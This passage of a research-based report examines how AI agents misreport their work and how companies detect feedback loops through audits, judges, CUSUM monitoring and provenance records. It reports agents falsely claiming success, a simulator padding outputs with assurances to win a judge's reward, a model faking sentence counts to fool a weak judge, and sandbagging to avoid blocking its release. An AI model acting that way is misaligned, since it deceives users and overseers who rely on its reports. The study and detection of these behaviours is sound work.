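The exact percentages depend on the tasks. The researchers developed the five reviews mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. A Claude model classified the reports, although it worked from a measured list of the files each agent had left unread. The results apply to long, demanding reviews and are weak evidence of how often agents overclaim in ordinary work.

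### Claims in real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues looked for false and unsupported claims in SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to make public. They sampled sessions at random, took one report from each, and compared its claims with the agent's earlier commands and their results. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or not supported by the records, and 100 of those contained two or more.

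To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, they used a different sample of 339 claims that the agent had corrected or admitted were wrong after a user challenged them.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending the finished work to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the list contained 10 |
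| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one component as the cause of silent audio, although no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as live and healthy, but the health check was for an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. The false claims often accompanied real work. In the first example, the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, so a grader that checked only test results would have found nothing wrong. The user noticed the problem because the original request for the change still showed a conflict.

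After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded computer time. A few much longer cases raised the means to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. The sample includes only claims that a user doubted and the agent then conceded were false. False claims that nobody doubted may differ in kind, and users may be able to disprove fewer of them at a glance.

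The same limitation applies to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 20,574 sessions. It counted a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 problems counted this way, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as a claim that an upload had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. If an agent's false claims became more convincing, developers would object to fewer of them and the figure could fall.

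Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. False reports can become less frequent even as their share of problems rises. For example, if problems fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages and the share rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 messages. The rise in share is also uncertain. Inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 26.7% of problems when developers used agents from the command line and 20.4% when they used them in a code editor, and command-line sessions became a larger part of the data over time. Within each group, the share rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

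The two studies of real sessions are not independent, because SWE-chat supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data, and Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from Tang and colleagues' annotations. Their percentages also measure different things from those in OverclaimBench. None of these percentages estimates c, the share of all failures that agents report as successes in ordinary use.

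### Checking a report against other evidence

An agent's records often contain what a checker needs to find a false claim. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, guided by their four categories, to compare each claim in a report with the work that preceded it. The baseline was the same model with a simple request to find unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims from the sampled reports, FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The baseline found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector's F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, about 13 points above the baseline's.

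FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. It also wrongly flagged some faithful claims because its standard of proof was too strict. In one case, it rejected a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, even though that installation normally creates it. The researchers scored the detector against their own annotations, which they acknowledge may contain some of the same errors the detector makes.

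In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict whether an agent would falsely claim to have completed its task. The classifier used the model's internal representations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text, rather than a comparison of the report with the records. They combined the representations from the agent's first step, the few steps before its final report, and the step that produced the report.

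On three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the classifier's F1 was between 0.786 and 0.801. The best language-model judges scored between 0.702 and 0.766 on the same runs, even when they could read the agent's records. The classifier's AUC was 0.909 to 0.934. This is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unfaithful run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and stronger judges might have closed the gap.

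Xu and colleagues also used the risk score while the agent was working. When the score passed a threshold, the software prompted the agent to check its progress against its records and disclose any failure. In tests on two of the models, this lowered the rate of unfaithful reports by 40.6 percentage points on average. For Qwen3-8B with neutral instructions, the rate fell from 73.6% to 16.4%. Asking that model to report its failures honestly instead lowered the rate to 33.1%, and doing both lowered it to 9.8%.

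All the unfaithful runs came from tasks that the researchers had made impossible, for example by removing a file, while many of the faithful ones came from tasks where everything worked. The classifier may therefore have been partly detecting that a task was going badly. It also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a model from another company usually does not have.

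A developer might want to use such a detector as a reward signal. Yang and colleagues caution against this because training a system on a monitor's outputs can make the monitor less informative.

### How training can strengthen the habit

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a reported success and 0 for an admitted failure. It checks the records in a share v of cases and deducts k points for every false claim it finds. If the agent has failed at a task, claiming success earns on average:

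**(1 − v) − v × k**

If the grader checks 20% of cases and only withholds the point when it catches a false claim of success (k = 0), the claim earns 0.8 points on average and admitting failure earns none. Admitting failure would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 4 points, or 1 point if the grader checked half of the cases. Completing the task would also earn the point, but the agent may rarely complete a hard task, so training has more chances to reinforce the false claim.

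Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for overclaiming but did not test it. They cite OpenAI's account of false claims by its o3 model, which the company attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The change may still have helped, but nobody can compare these models with versions trained without it.

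An agent could also learn to overclaim even if its grader doesn't accept false claims. If the agent completes nearly all of its training tasks, its claims of success are nearly always true, so training gives it no reason to distinguish finishing a task from saying that it has finished.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to write assurances because a judge rewarded them. The model predicts what a terminal, website or other program would return after an agent's action. During training, the judge, itself a language model, scored each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The model began to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

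To counter this, the developers added a reward from programs that checked some of the predictions and could not be influenced by wording. They combined one part of this reward with nine parts of the judge's. They also told the judge to grade predictable content by exact match, so that praise inserted there earned nothing, and showed it the simulator's prediction but not its reasoning. The assurances were invented program output, not reports on the simulator's own work, but an agent that practised in such a simulator could receive a success message after an operation that should have failed.

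### Honest reporting that varies between training runs

Training can discourage a system from admitting mistakes even if the grader ignores the admissions. The reward applies to the whole answer, so a low score for a failed answer makes both the mistake and the admission less likely.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in a small model trained on arithmetic puzzles. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, the share of failures that the model admitted rose by 19 points on average when the admissions were shielded from the penalty for the wrong answer.

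Other influences on the model's reports were larger. The researchers repeated the same training 20 times, rewarding only correct answers. Across runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the test puzzles, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. It falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures, and in the remaining failures it ended without comment. Admissions became more common in ten runs and less common in the other ten, so training on outcomes had no consistent effect on honesty.

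Very small differences between training runs could lead to very different admission rates. In one test, Feng and colleagues saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the random choices in its later answers. The final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%, the widest spread among eight such tests. A company that retrains its agent every month could therefore see the number of admitted failures change severalfold with little change in the agent's skill.

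The same thing happened with a phrase unrelated to failure. The researchers trained the model on examples that sometimes contained "Thanks for the question" but gave no rule for when to use it. After further training, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Behaviour seems to drift when training doesn't specify it, and a clear rule can prevent this.

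For admissions, Feng and colleagues tried penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers. This made the admission rate much more consistent between runs. With the penalty, the smaller models solved fewer problems, while a model with 7 billion parameters solved slightly more.

### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honest reporting directly. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades the confession for honesty and completeness. This grade does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it gained by cheating and receives an additional reward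 for admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and other misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. The share of violations that went unconfessed is higher, unless every answer broke an instruction. If a quarter of the answers did, for example, the model would have failed to confess about 18% of its violations.

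In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that were not that length. The answers increasingly fooled the judge, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

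*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training with the same judge could encourage cheating on a task but honesty in a confession about it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on average than trying. When the model confesses, a denial might also fool the judge half of the time. But a true admission can point to the line of code that cheats, which the judge can easily confirm. If the judge accepts true admissions more than 50% of the time, honesty earns the higher reward.

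This argument depends on the model knowing what it did wrong. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. The argument would also weaken if the model became better at predicting which denials the judge would accept, because a denial is as hard to check as the original answer and the model would have less reason to be honest. OpenAI's experiments were small and do not show whether the method would still work with much more training.

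In a later comparison with a newer training run, Barak and colleagues found that training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, it more often named the instruction it had broken instead of saying that it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly to avoid a consequence). The model usually admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so because a high score would have stopped its release.

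The researchers also tested whether a monitor did better with a confession than with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. The monitor did worse with the confession in many cases and better in some. Many of these tests concerned whether a hint had influenced the answer, and a model might not treat being influenced by a hint as a fault to confess.

Models can also admit to things that may not be true. In a separate test, *Did you lie?* (2026) counted how often models without confession training admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to each trait in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. Some of the admissions may have been accurate, since language models sometimes invent citations without being trained to.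 A company that counted every admission as an error would still get very different error rates for these models, for reasons unrelated to their work.

Confessions do not prevent misbehaviour, and their fixed format limits what they can reveal. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer every question honestly and still omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The billing chatbot could truthfully confirm that it had checked all 40 contracts for wrong late fees without mentioning that it had also changed their payment dates.

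## How loops are detected in reporting and monitoring

Complaints, reviewers' verdicts and a system's own reports can all look better while the system makes as many errors as before. To notice this, a company needs to compare these sources with evidence the system has had little chance to influence.

### Comparing complaints with an audit sample

An audit sample is a set of outputs chosen at random and checked independently, whether or not anyone complained about them. The share of wrong outputs in the sample estimates the true error rate. Once the company has removed complaints about correct answers, it can calculate:

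**reporting yield = report rate / audited error rate**

The billing chatbot at first received 24 reports per 10,000 answers, a report rate of 0.24%. If an audit finds that 5% of answers are wrong, the yield is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. After the update, reports fell to 12 a day, and the reports alone could not show why. The table gives the average result of auditing 2,200 answers in each case.

| What changed | Wrong answers in the audit | Audited error rate | Reports per 10,000 answers | Reporting yield |
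|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the update) | 110 | 5% | 24 | 4.8% |
| The chatbot errs half as often | 55 | 2.5% | 12 | 4.8% |
| Reviewers notice half as many errors | 110 | 5% | 12 | 2.4% |
| Errors double and become much harder to notice | 220 | 10% | 12 | 1.2% |

If reports fall after an update but the audited error rate does not, the reporting yield (the number of reports per error) has fallen. This comparison does not show whether people are checking fewer outputs, noticing fewer errors or reporting fewer of the errors they notice. It also does not show whether the update is responsible, since the company might have moved the thumbs-down button in the same week. To test whether the update is responsible, the company could give the new version to a random half of its customers and audit both halves. Moving the button would lower the yield in both groups, while a drop only in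 the group with the new version would suggest that the update caused it.

The number of answers to audit depends on the size of the change the company wants to detect. To compare error rates p₁ and p₂ between two periods, it needs about this many answers from each:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). To tell an error rate of 5% from one of 7%, the company needs to check 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651)/0.0004, or about 2,200 answers per period. Telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,200 answers, and 5% from 10% about 430. At five minutes per answer, checking 2,200 takes about 183 hours, so the company might spread the work over a month.

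An audit of this size tracks rare errors poorly. If a kind of error never appears in the 2,200 audited answers, it could still affect up to about 0.14% of all answers (3 divided by 2,200, at 95% confidence), or about 14 a day.

Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flag 2% of correct ones. A true error rate of 5% then appears as 0.8 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 5.9%, and a true rate of 7% appears as about 7.5%. The measured difference is smaller than the real one, so the company would need to audit about 4,000 answers per period instead of 2,200 to detect it.

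If auditors deferred to the chatbot, the damage would be greater, because the audited error rate would fall along with the report rate and the yield would look healthy. Auditors should therefore work out each answer before they see the chatbot's.

### Estimating how many errors reviewers miss

A company can measure n, the chance that a reviewer notices an error, by planting errors. Suppose it adds 100 wrong answers to its paid checkers' queue without telling them, and they flag 60. Then n is about 60% for such errors, give or take 10 percentage points. If the checkers also flagged 30 real errors in the same queue, the queue probably contained about 30/0.6 = 50 real errors. The checkers must judge every answer in the queue, so s, the chance of inspection, does not affect the result.

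The estimate is wrong if the planted errors are easier or harder to spot than the real ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. Suppose a company planted only swapped digits, and the queue contained 100 misapplied rules. The checkers would flag 31 of these, and the company would estimate a total of 38 (31/0.82). Planting errors from earlier audits is more realistic, but it leaves out the kinds of errors that auditors missed. The company also has to keep planted errors out of its training data and away from customers, so it cannot use them to measure what customers notice.

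Capture-recapture needs no known errors. Ecologists use it to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and later see how many of a new catch carry marks. With errors, two reviewers independently check the same batch of answers. Suppose one finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, the batch contains twice 30:

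**estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60**

Between them, the reviewers found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain.

The calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. This assumption fails when both defer to the chatbot. Suppose the batch contains 120 errors, and the chatbot explains half of them so convincingly that both reviewers accept them. The reviewers could still find 40 and 30 of the other 60, with 20 in common, and the estimate would be 60, half the true number. Hiding the chatbot's answers would help, but some errors are hard for everyone to see. Two language models can also miss the same errors, as the judges did in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

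The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on tone, they might find only 5 errors in common, which would give an estimated total of 240.

### Test sets that the system cannot change

A fixed test set consists of cases with trusted labels that the company keeps out of training and reuses for every version. Since the cases and labels stay the same, new kinds of customer questions or more lenient reviewers cannot affect the score. If the audited error rate rises while the score on the fixed set holds steady, the new errors are probably of a kind the set does not contain.

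Even when the test labels are clean, a loop can show up in one performance measure and not in another. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same palliative-care loop as their later paper. They trained a logistic regression model on 10% of the records, updated it with another 70%, and tested it on the remaining 20%, whose labels the model could not alter. Over 50 updates, the model's AUC stayed about the same, but its false positive rate, the share of survivors the model had predicted would die, kept rising from an initial 20%.

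AUC was misleading because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on the threshold above which it predicts death. After each update, the researchers reset the threshold to give a 20% false positive rate on the training and update records. Many earlier false alarms were now labeled as deaths in those records, so they no longer counted as false positives.

A simplified example shows how this pushes the threshold down. Suppose the ranking never changes and the hospital sets the threshold to flag 20% of the survivors in its latest records. Of 100 patients who would have survived, the model flags 20, and all 20 die after doctors withdraw treatment. The 80 recorded survivors all scored below the threshold, so the hospital has to lower it to flag 16 of them. The model then flags 36 of the next 100 such patients, and about 49 of 100 after another reset. The AUC stays the same throughout,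 and the false positive rate calculated from the hospital's records is 20% after every reset, so the hospital can detect the increase only with labels that the model has not influenced.

In the simulation, keeping the clean records from before deployment slowed the increase, while leaving the threshold unchanged made it worse. A loop sometimes affects the AUC. With random forests, which are more flexible models, the loop lowered the updated model's AUC below that of a model that was never updated.

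Adam and colleagues also propose a test for hospitals without clean labels. It compares two periods, before and after deployment, by the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted. When false alarms turn into recorded deaths, they count as correct predictions, so this share rises. The table shows how many new records the test needed in simulations.

| False positive rate at the start | Records used for training | New records needed to detect the loop | False positive rate by then |
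|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 25.4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 440 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 26.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 45.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 19.2% |

With more training data, the test detected the loop before it had done measurable harm, but with little data, the false positive rate had already more than doubled by the time of detection. A real improvement in the model would also trigger the test, and a change in the patients could too. The researchers removed the effect of patient changes by shuffling records from different years.

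Fixed test sets go out of date, and they cannot reveal problems they have no cases for. OpenAI's prepared tests, for example, did not measure sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Developers who repeatedly use the same set to choose between versions also gradually fit the system to that set.

### Cases handled without the system

Cases that people handle without the system also provide independent evidence. The billing company could send a random 2% of questions to staff who answer them without the chatbot. If the other customers later dispute their bills more often than this group, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance, the chatbot is the likely cause because the group was chosen at random. The staff's answers also provide labels that nobody copied from the chatbot.

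The method takes time, and a small group gives imprecise results. The staff may also have picked up the chatbot's habits from earlier work with it, as participants in the faces experiment did. In medicine, withholding a useful prediction can be unethical. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) mentions randomly choosing patients to receive no recommendation from the model, but only where this is ethical.

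Unless a hospital withholds a model's predictions from some patients' doctors, it has to judge the model by patients whose doctors saw them. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40 of 100 high-risk patients would return to hospital within a month without follow-up. Doctors book follow-up appointments for all 100, which halves the risk, and only 20 return. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk, even though its prediction was correct. This is the opposite of the palliative-care simulation, where the loop made false predictions look correct.

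*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared ways to correct for this in a simulation of such a model. All of them used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up how far results fall short of a standard, counting from whichever earlier moment gives the largest total, and raises an alarm when that total passes a limit. In the billing audit, each wrong answer could add 0.95 and each correct one subtract 0.05. These balance on average at a 5% error rate, but at 7% the sum grows by about 20 for every 1,000 audited answers.

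The researchers tried three things to monitor:

- how often the model's positive and negative predictions came true on average;
- the same figures within particular groups of patients;
- whether the predicted risks were more extreme than the real ones in any group.

They monitored each of these with ordinary hospital data and with data in which chance partly decided who got a follow-up. They also ran a naive version that ignored the model's effect on doctors. In each of 12 scenarios, the risk for some or all patients rose suddenly after the 500th patient.

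The naive version was the fastest to raise an alarm when the risk rose for everyone, partly because its measure had already dropped when doctors began to act on the predictions. In other scenarios, it was among the slowest. Of the corrected versions, the check for overconfident predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the change, especially when it was small or affected few patients. Its alarms are harder to interpret, because the model may have been slightly overconfident about some small group from the start.

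Randomised follow-ups sped up detection in scenarios where the change concerned patients who got a follow-up, because more patients then got one. They slowed detection where the change concerned patients who did not get one.

With ordinary data, the corrections work only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. The two methods that track correct predictions also use inverse-probability weighting, so every kind of patient must have some chance of getting each treatment. Feng and colleagues point out that this second condition is more likely to fail when the model is accurate. They consider the overconfidence check on ordinary data a reasonable choice for their example because it does not need that condition.

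The 2022 paper instead monitored only patients who received standard care, since no extra treatment had changed their outcomes. It tracked whether patients with a given predicted risk still had the same actual risk. This works if, among patients with the same prediction, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment, or if any bias in that choice stays constant. In one simulation, the chance of detecting a change in patients' risk dropped by 30% when doctors changed how they chose whom to treat at the same time.

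Heavy trust in the model could also delay detection. When doctors treated nearly everyone above a 50% predicted risk, few high-risk patients were left to monitor, so a change that mainly affected high-risk patients took much longer to detect. Trust made little difference when the change affected low-risk patients just as much.

Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 patients later with retraining. After a smaller change, fewer than half of the runs with retraining raised an alarm, often because the model had adapted before the monitoring had enough evidence. Feng and colleagues therefore describe the time to an alarm as the outcome of a competition between monitoring and updating. Their method remains valid only if the hospital uses separate records for monitoring and updating.

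They also tested the method on real records with a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a version of the model that never changed, while a continually retrained version kept making accurate risk estimates. Most of the other evidence in both papers comes from simulations in which the researchers knew when the change occurred.

### Tracing where training data came from

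Once a company knows that an error is spreading, it has to find out how the error entered the training data. It can do this if it has recorded, for every training item, which version of the model wrote the output, which report led to the label, and whether the reviewer had seen the model's answer.

Suppose an audit finds that the billing chatbot has started quoting a late fee of $15 instead of $12. The company searches its training data and finds 180 examples with the wrong figure. Provenance records show that 150 of them are answers from the previous version that reviewers approved. The company can remove these examples, recheck other labels from the same reviewers and version, and retrain the model. The records also show what share of the labels came from the model, which is the p in Taori and Hashimoto's limit on how far a bias can grow.

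Provenance shows how an example got into the data, but not how much it changed the model. To measure that, the company has to train one version with the suspect examples and one without them, then compare the two. OpenAI published no such comparison for its goblin examples. Provenance records can also mislead if they are too coarse. A label marked "human" may be a copy of the model's answer, so the record needs to show whether the reviewer had seen that answer.

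### Counting changes in behaviour

Some loops can be detected with simple counts, without correct labels. Cursor monitored how often Composer made edits, which allowed Jackson and colleagues to notice that it was avoiding them. OpenAI measured the spread of goblins by counting words.

Such counts are precise because they can cover every output. If a phrase appears in 1% of the billing chatbot's 10,000 daily answers, a rise to 1.5% increases the daily count from 100 to 150. Chance alone would typically change the count by about 10, so the company could see the rise within a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same rise from samples, it would need about 7,700 answers from each period.

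Someone has to choose what to count. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because a researcher who had noticed a few asked for it. According to the company, the habit, unlike many other faults, had not shown up as a falling test score or a jump in a training measurement.

A company could count every word, but it would get many false alarms. If it compared the counts of 20,000 words after each release, with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a false alarm for each word, it would expect 20 alarms even if nothing had changed. New products and news stories would set off more. People would still have to decide which changes mattered.

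A change in a count may also be harmless or even welcome. Fewer edits could mean that an assistant has become suitably careful. Many errors do not affect such counts at all, since a chatbot can state the wrong late fee in the same words as the right one.

### Combining the methods at Meta

Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe a system at Meta that combines several of these methods to monitor AI agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Language-model judges check conversations against each business's catalogue, prices and procedures. Meta relies mainly on these judges rather than on explicit user feedback, which can be sparse and come mostly from a small group. The judges distinguish capability gaps, where the agent had the information it needed but failed, from knowledge gaps, where the business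 had never supplied the information.

The judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, the label stands. If they disagree, a more experienced reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them. A disagreement can lead Meta to correct the label, revise the guidelines or improve the judge. Such an audit can find mistakes that the judge and the reviewer share only if it includes labels on which they agreed.

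Meta also keeps golden sets, collections of cases with carefully checked labels, and renews them with newly decided cases. It uses them to test reviewers and assign their work. Meta mixes some golden cases unannounced into the reviewers' ordinary work, much like planted errors. It tests each new version of the judge on a separate set that stays fixed.

Luo and Gao measure both people and judges by their net detection rate, the share of real failures that they flag minus the share of good conversations that they wrongly flag. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one who flags conversations at random scores 0. It determines how the true failure rate appears in the measurements:

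**measured rate = share of good conversations wrongly flagged + net detection rate × true rate**

The billing auditors have a net detection rate of 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78, so the formula again gives a measured error rate of 5.9% when the true rate is 5%. Agreement between reviewers can't replace this measure, because reviewers who never flag anything agree perfectly but have a net detection rate of 0.

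The judges had already been in use for more than a year when Meta first measured their net detection rate on live conversations.

| Audit | Capability gaps | Knowledge gaps |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Final | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparison, at the final audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

At the first audit, the judges detected capability gaps no better than chance, although measurements of the system's separate parts had looked acceptable. Luo and Gao say that combining the judges with human reviewers had compensated for the judges' weakness. On task completion for one agent, the combined process was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the judge alone and 67.9% for reviewers alone. The paper gives no margins of error.

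Meta revised its guidelines, released new judges and trained reviewers over the same period, so no single change can be credited with the later gains. Testing reviewers on golden sets every two weeks did lead to more than 70 reassignments. When measured quality dropped on one product, an investigation helped raise the share of failed conversations detected from 58% to 80%. On another product, the share of knowledge gaps detected rose from 24% to 81%.

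The improvement then levelled off for ten weeks, after which the reviewers' labels stopped disagreeing with the audit. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' scores as unmeasurable from that point on, although the scores would have looked perfect. They do not explain what happened, but the audit may no longer have been independent of the labels it was checking. Disagreement also fell in the copying model of reviewers, while the system's errors increased.

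Luo and Gao describe the overall loop as deployed, but in their diagram they mark some elements as planned extensions, which they don't name in the text. Their results show that the audits, fortnightly reviewer tests and investigations were running. They give no separate results for the unannounced golden cases, so it is unclear how well those work.

### Legal duties

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must eliminate the risk that possibly biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take appropriate measures against any such loops. Article 15(4) does not specify how to detect a loop or how much remaining risk is acceptable.

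This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. These systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of August 2, 2028.

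A bank's lending model would therefore probably be covered, but the billing chatbot probably would not. It is less clear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it every few months. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems are also expected to monitor them after release. The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this monitoring as key to managing the risks of systems that keep learning.

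In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact.

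The FDA first finalised this guidance on December 4, 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025. Its recommendations are not legally binding, unlike the duty in Article 15(4). A manufacturer that plans to retrain a device on hospital records could use the validation part of its plan to explain how it will get test labels that the device has not influenced. Otherwise, a device whose false alarms had changed the records could pass validation against those records.
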